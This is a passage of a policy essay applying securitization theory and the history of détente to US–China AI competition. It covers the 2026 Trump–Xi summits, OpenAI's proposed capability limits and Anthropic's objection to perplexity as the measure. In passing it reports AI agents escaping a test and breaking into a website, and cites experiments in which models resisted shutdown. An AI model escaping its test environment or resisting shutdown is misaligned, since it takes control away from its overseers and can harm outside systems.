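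Several conditions made this possible. Nuclear weapons had ruled out victory by war, and the West German conservative Franz Josef Strauss observed that revolution could not change Europe either. Change therefore needed some consent from the people in power. Willy Brandt, who became West German chancellor in 1969, concluded that his country had to accept the status quo "in order to overcome the status quo". His government recognized the postwar borders in treaties with Moscow and Warsaw in 1970, and signed a treaty with East Germany in 1972. That year the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to freeze their numbers of missile launchers, which each side could count by satellite.

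In 1975, 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act. The Soviet bloc got recognition of its borders, and in return its governments made promises about human rights and contact between people. Wæver reads much of the diplomacy that followed as bargaining over how far the eastern regimes could use extraordinary means to limit that contact. The bargain had moral drawbacks. Wæver opposed direct Western government support for opposition groups in the East and conceded that critics could call his position conservative. The regimes also broke their promises: when Czechoslovak dissidents cited the Helsinki commitments in a manifesto called Charter 77, their government jailed several of them.

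Détente between the superpowers broke down within a decade. Americans resented Soviet and Cuban intervention in Angola and later in Ethiopia. In March 1976 President Gerald Ford, whom Ronald Reagan was challenging for the Republican nomination, stopped using the word "détente". The Soviet Union then deployed the SS-20, a missile whose range was too short for the arms talks to cover, and in December 1979 NATO decided to deploy new missiles in response. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan two weeks later. In January 1980 President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on the second arms treaty, SALT II.

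Two details of the breakdown of détente matter for AI. First, the superpowers had competed hardest in whatever the agreements left out. The 1972 freeze covered launchers but not warheads, so both sides fitted more warheads to each missile. Second, the written limits outlasted détente. Although the Senate never approved SALT II, Washington and Moscow kept broadly within its terms until 1986 because the text was specific and each side could see roughly what the other was doing.

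Wæver thought détente was possible only "when the fundamental structure is stable", and the comparison with AI is weakest on this point. By 1970 neither superpower expected to disarm the other. The gap between the leading American and Chinese AI models changes from month to month, and some people in both countries think one side can win the race. A government that hopes to win soon has less reason to accept the status quo than Brandt did.

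### From Lima to Shenzhen

On November 16, 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. It was stabilization on a very small scale, because each country kept its weapons and its AI programmes, neither had shown much interest in giving AI control of that decision, and they set up no way to verify compliance.

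Trump and Xi discussed AI in Washington in September 2026. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the leaders agreed to create the channel, but Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reports only that they would continue a dialogue and discuss a way to notify each other of incidents. On regulating advanced AI, Trump said he would "leave it exactly where it is". His trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the meeting had produced "no specific new AI developments".

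Even a modest channel could be worth having because it makes conflict less likely, although it doesn't lessen the rivalry. Suppose an American company's AI agents escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did that summer, but broke into a Chinese power company instead of an American website. Chinese officials would have to work out quickly whether the United States had attacked them. Washington could call to tell them it was an accident and help them stop it. The Moscow–Washington hotline had a similar purpose, and the two governments set it up in 1963, years before détente began.

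The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but this does not show that they understand the term the same way. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence again in Shenzhen on November 19 without going into what it meant.

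Each side described the Shenzhen talks differently. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made the most specific statement the next day, in a television interview. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) summarizes his claim as covering military decisions in general, which would go well beyond the nuclear promise made in Lima.

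Bessent's exact words are less clear. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that such a system makes, and that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first phrase would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not. The agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), so nobody can settle the point by reading it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work.

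Bessent insisted that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". That fits stabilization fairly well, since the two governments agreed to treat one danger separately and kept competing over the rest. Just before the meeting, Washington had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China. Brandt accepted the existing order as a first step towards changing it, but neither Trump nor Xi has described what would follow their understanding.

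The setting was more encouraging than the wording. According to BigGo Finance, the leaders also discussed about $60 billion in tariff cuts, Chinese purchases of American farm goods and an extension of their trade truce. Governments do not usually negotiate questions of national survival alongside routine trade issues. AI may have been on the agenda only because both leaders wanted something to announce, which is also normal politics.

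### A limit on capability

OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something closer to rearticulation on November 30. They wanted AI developers to agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would move over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. If the leading developers in both countries accepted such a scheme, they would have to compete on safeguards as well as speed, since better safeguards would let them go further.

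A limit needs a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the word that actually comes next at each of N positions, then

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ]

Suppose the text has only two words, and the model gave the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. The perplexity is 4, so on average the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would mean that perplexity couldn't fall below a certain value.

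Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. This training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, so it can make the model much better at breaking into networks without making it any better at predicting the next word.

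The objection is strong, because a limit on perplexity alone would probably move the AI competition into reinforcement learning, where it might be harder to see, just as the 1972 freeze on launchers moved the competition to warheads. Limits on several measures together, such as perplexity, total computing power and scores on tests of dangerous abilities, would be harder to evade, but they would also give rivals more to argue about.

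Kaplan and the OpenAI leaders were at least arguing about how to measure a limit, and Kaplan did not dismiss the idea by pointing to China. This kind of bargaining is normal politics. But it took place between two companies, and Hansen warns that handing an issue to technical experts can take it out of public debate just as securitization does. How much more capable than people a machine should be allowed to become is a political decision, and two chief scientists who chose the number themselves would be making it without consulting anyone else.

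### Routine regulation

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells favour governments handling AI through conventional policymaking, without routinely resorting to securitization. They argue that managing risks gives more lasting and cooperative results than identifying threats. The reporting duties in Biden's 2023 executive order were an early attempt at this approach. However, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that even this order treated AI as exceptional, because it managed AI differently from other risks and named national security as something AI could harm.

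Riskification is also not quite normal politics, because it keeps safety margins out of the usual bargaining. Aviation shows that people can be comfortable with this limit. Legislators argue about the aviation authority's budget and powers, but they seldom ask it to approve an unsafe aircraft because a foreign manufacturer is ahead.

Handling an issue quietly, as a technical matter, can protect a policy. Hansen imagines an affordable cure for HIV/AIDS that makes the disease a matter for health administrators. Keeping it out of public debate might then protect the funding and stop people from treating patients as a threat again. But keeping an issue out of public debate can also be dangerous. In Hansen's example, the authorities in postwar Yugoslavia suppressed discussion of the atrocities that Serbian and Croatian forces had committed during the Second World War. Politicians revived the memories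 in the late 1980s and used them to rally people for new conflicts.

AI regulation could be fragile in the same way. If specialists set the rules with little public involvement, voters would not be particularly attached to them when an impressive Chinese model appeared and someone blamed the rules. Domestic regulation also doesn't address the fear of China, because testing an American model doesn't show what a rival is building. Routine regulation therefore probably needs some accompanying diplomacy to last.

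### Changing the threat and keeping the emergency

Many people who want to end the race point to a greater danger, replacing "China will win" with "AI may kill us all". In Hansen's scheme this is replacement, and it may bring back much of what made the race claim troubling. The new claim also warns of an urgent threat to survival, and it too can justify secrecy or sweeping powers. Wæver held that people can leave a security problem behind only by moving away from the language of security, so on his view warning of a greater threat is the wrong way to return the race to normal politics.

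Hansen suggests asking whether the new threat differs in kind from the old one. Wæver's example is postwar Europe, where leaders treated the continent's past as the danger. A warning that Europe might return to its old wars is still a security claim, but it gives the French and the Germans a reason to examine their own conduct rather than to arm against each other.

Fear of uncontrolled AI could replace fear of China without creating another foreign enemy, because the dangerous system may well be one's own. An American who worries about losing control of AI has to look first at laboratories in California. The American and Chinese governments could share this worry without treating each other as the enemy, and Xi and Trump have each endorsed some version of human control. This makes the replacement more promising than Turkey's, which exchanged one feared neighbour for another.

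But the two fears can also combine, as they do for Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei. Dodge and Hochberg combine them too, citing experiments in which AI models resisted being shut down and concluding that it is incredibly important to control the spread of the technology, by which they mean denying it to China. If the public hears warnings about both AI and China, it may come to see both as emergencies.

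The measures people propose are a better guide to whether AI can return to normal politics than how alarmed they sound. Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone can still ask a legislature to pass a testing law, with hearings, amendments and a date for review. The claim becomes hard to reverse when its supporters ask for powers that nobody can question later. But if the danger is as large as some researchers think, playing it down to keep politics calm would mislead the people who have to decide, and Wæver's exception for blocking the worst would apply.

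### What keeps the race going

A securitization can last longer than the speeches that began it. Hansen notes that some become so well established in institutions that nobody has to argue for them any more, which makes them harder to reverse. Missile programmes, for example, survived the discovery that there was no missile gap. Today's equivalents include export control offices, military AI units, the federal task force on superintelligence, and private projects such as Stargate, the $500 billion data centre plan that Trump announced at the White House in January 2025. Whatever the people who work on them think of China, their budgets and careers depend on the race.

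Secrecy makes this worse, because people cannot object to measures they know nothing about. Hansen suggests bringing established practices back to public attention, so that the responsible politicians must defend them or cut them back. An expiry date does this automatically. If every export restriction lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed it, officials would have to explain each time what it had achieved.

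Opponents of an agreement stress the obstacle of verification most. Dodge and Hochberg argue that computing time, model weights and engineering talent cannot be inspected or capped as missiles can, and put the chance that a treaty would limit advanced work in autocratic states at "essentially zero". They also recall President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" programme, which shared nuclear technology for peaceful use and sometimes helped recipients build weapons.

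But their support for strict export controls weakens this argument, because they believe the controls could hold for up to ten years. If governments can track chips well enough to keep them from China, they can track them well enough to learn something about who is training very large models. Dodge and Hochberg admit that present enforcement leaks badly, and cite Singapore's prosecution of three men over servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips. Those leaks are a problem for export controls as well as for an agreement.

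Some promises are also easier to verify than others. Inspectors could find a large data centre, but they could not easily confirm that a human makes each military decision, which is the subject of the Shenzhen understanding and one of the hardest things to verify. An officer who approves a machine's every suggestion within two seconds is formally in control, and the army could change the software after the inspectors had left.

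Leaders' own incentives also matter, because a common limit on capability would bind the front-runner first and let the other side catch up. An American president who values the lead will see even a sensible limit as a loss. Dodge and Hochberg suspect that China favours arms control because it is behind and wants everyone else to slow down. They may be right about the motive, but a country that is behind can also sincerely fear what the front-runner is building. Ford's retreat from the word "détente" shows how quickly a leader's incentives can change when a rival at home calls restraint weakness.

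### Signs to look for

Friendly words are poor evidence of desecuritization. Hansen describes politicians who stop calling immigrants a threat and instead say that immigrants would be "better helped in their own environments", while border controls stay as harsh as before. Researchers should therefore look at practice as well as speech.

| Sign | Present in early December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Leaders weigh the lead over China against other goals | Partly. Trump accepts guardrails that would not leave America far behind, but opposes "robust" regulation |
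| Legislators bargain over AI rules in public | Yes in the United States, although Congress has passed no general AI law |
| The two governments put their commitments in writing | Only the nuclear promise of 2024. The wider military one has no published text |
| Each side can check what the other does | No |
| Restrictions aimed at the rival ease, or officials have to justify them afresh | No. Washington tightened chip exports just before the Shenzhen meeting |
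| Developers accept common limits | No. OpenAI has proposed them, and Anthropic disputes the measure |

The signs present so far mostly involve talk and bargaining, and binding commitments are missing. Stabilization has begun, but it has not gone as far as détente had by 1972. American domestic politics is further along than relations with China. Still, the bargaining in Congress does not prove that anything has been desecuritized, because much of it would have looked the same if nobody had ever mentioned a race.

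A better test will come when a Chinese developer next surprises Washington. In January 2025, David Sacks used DeepSeek's R1 to defend the repeal of Biden's AI safety order. If officials respond to the next surprise by asking what the model can do and whether any particular American rule made a difference, they will be treating China's progress as a fact to weigh in an ordinary policy decision.
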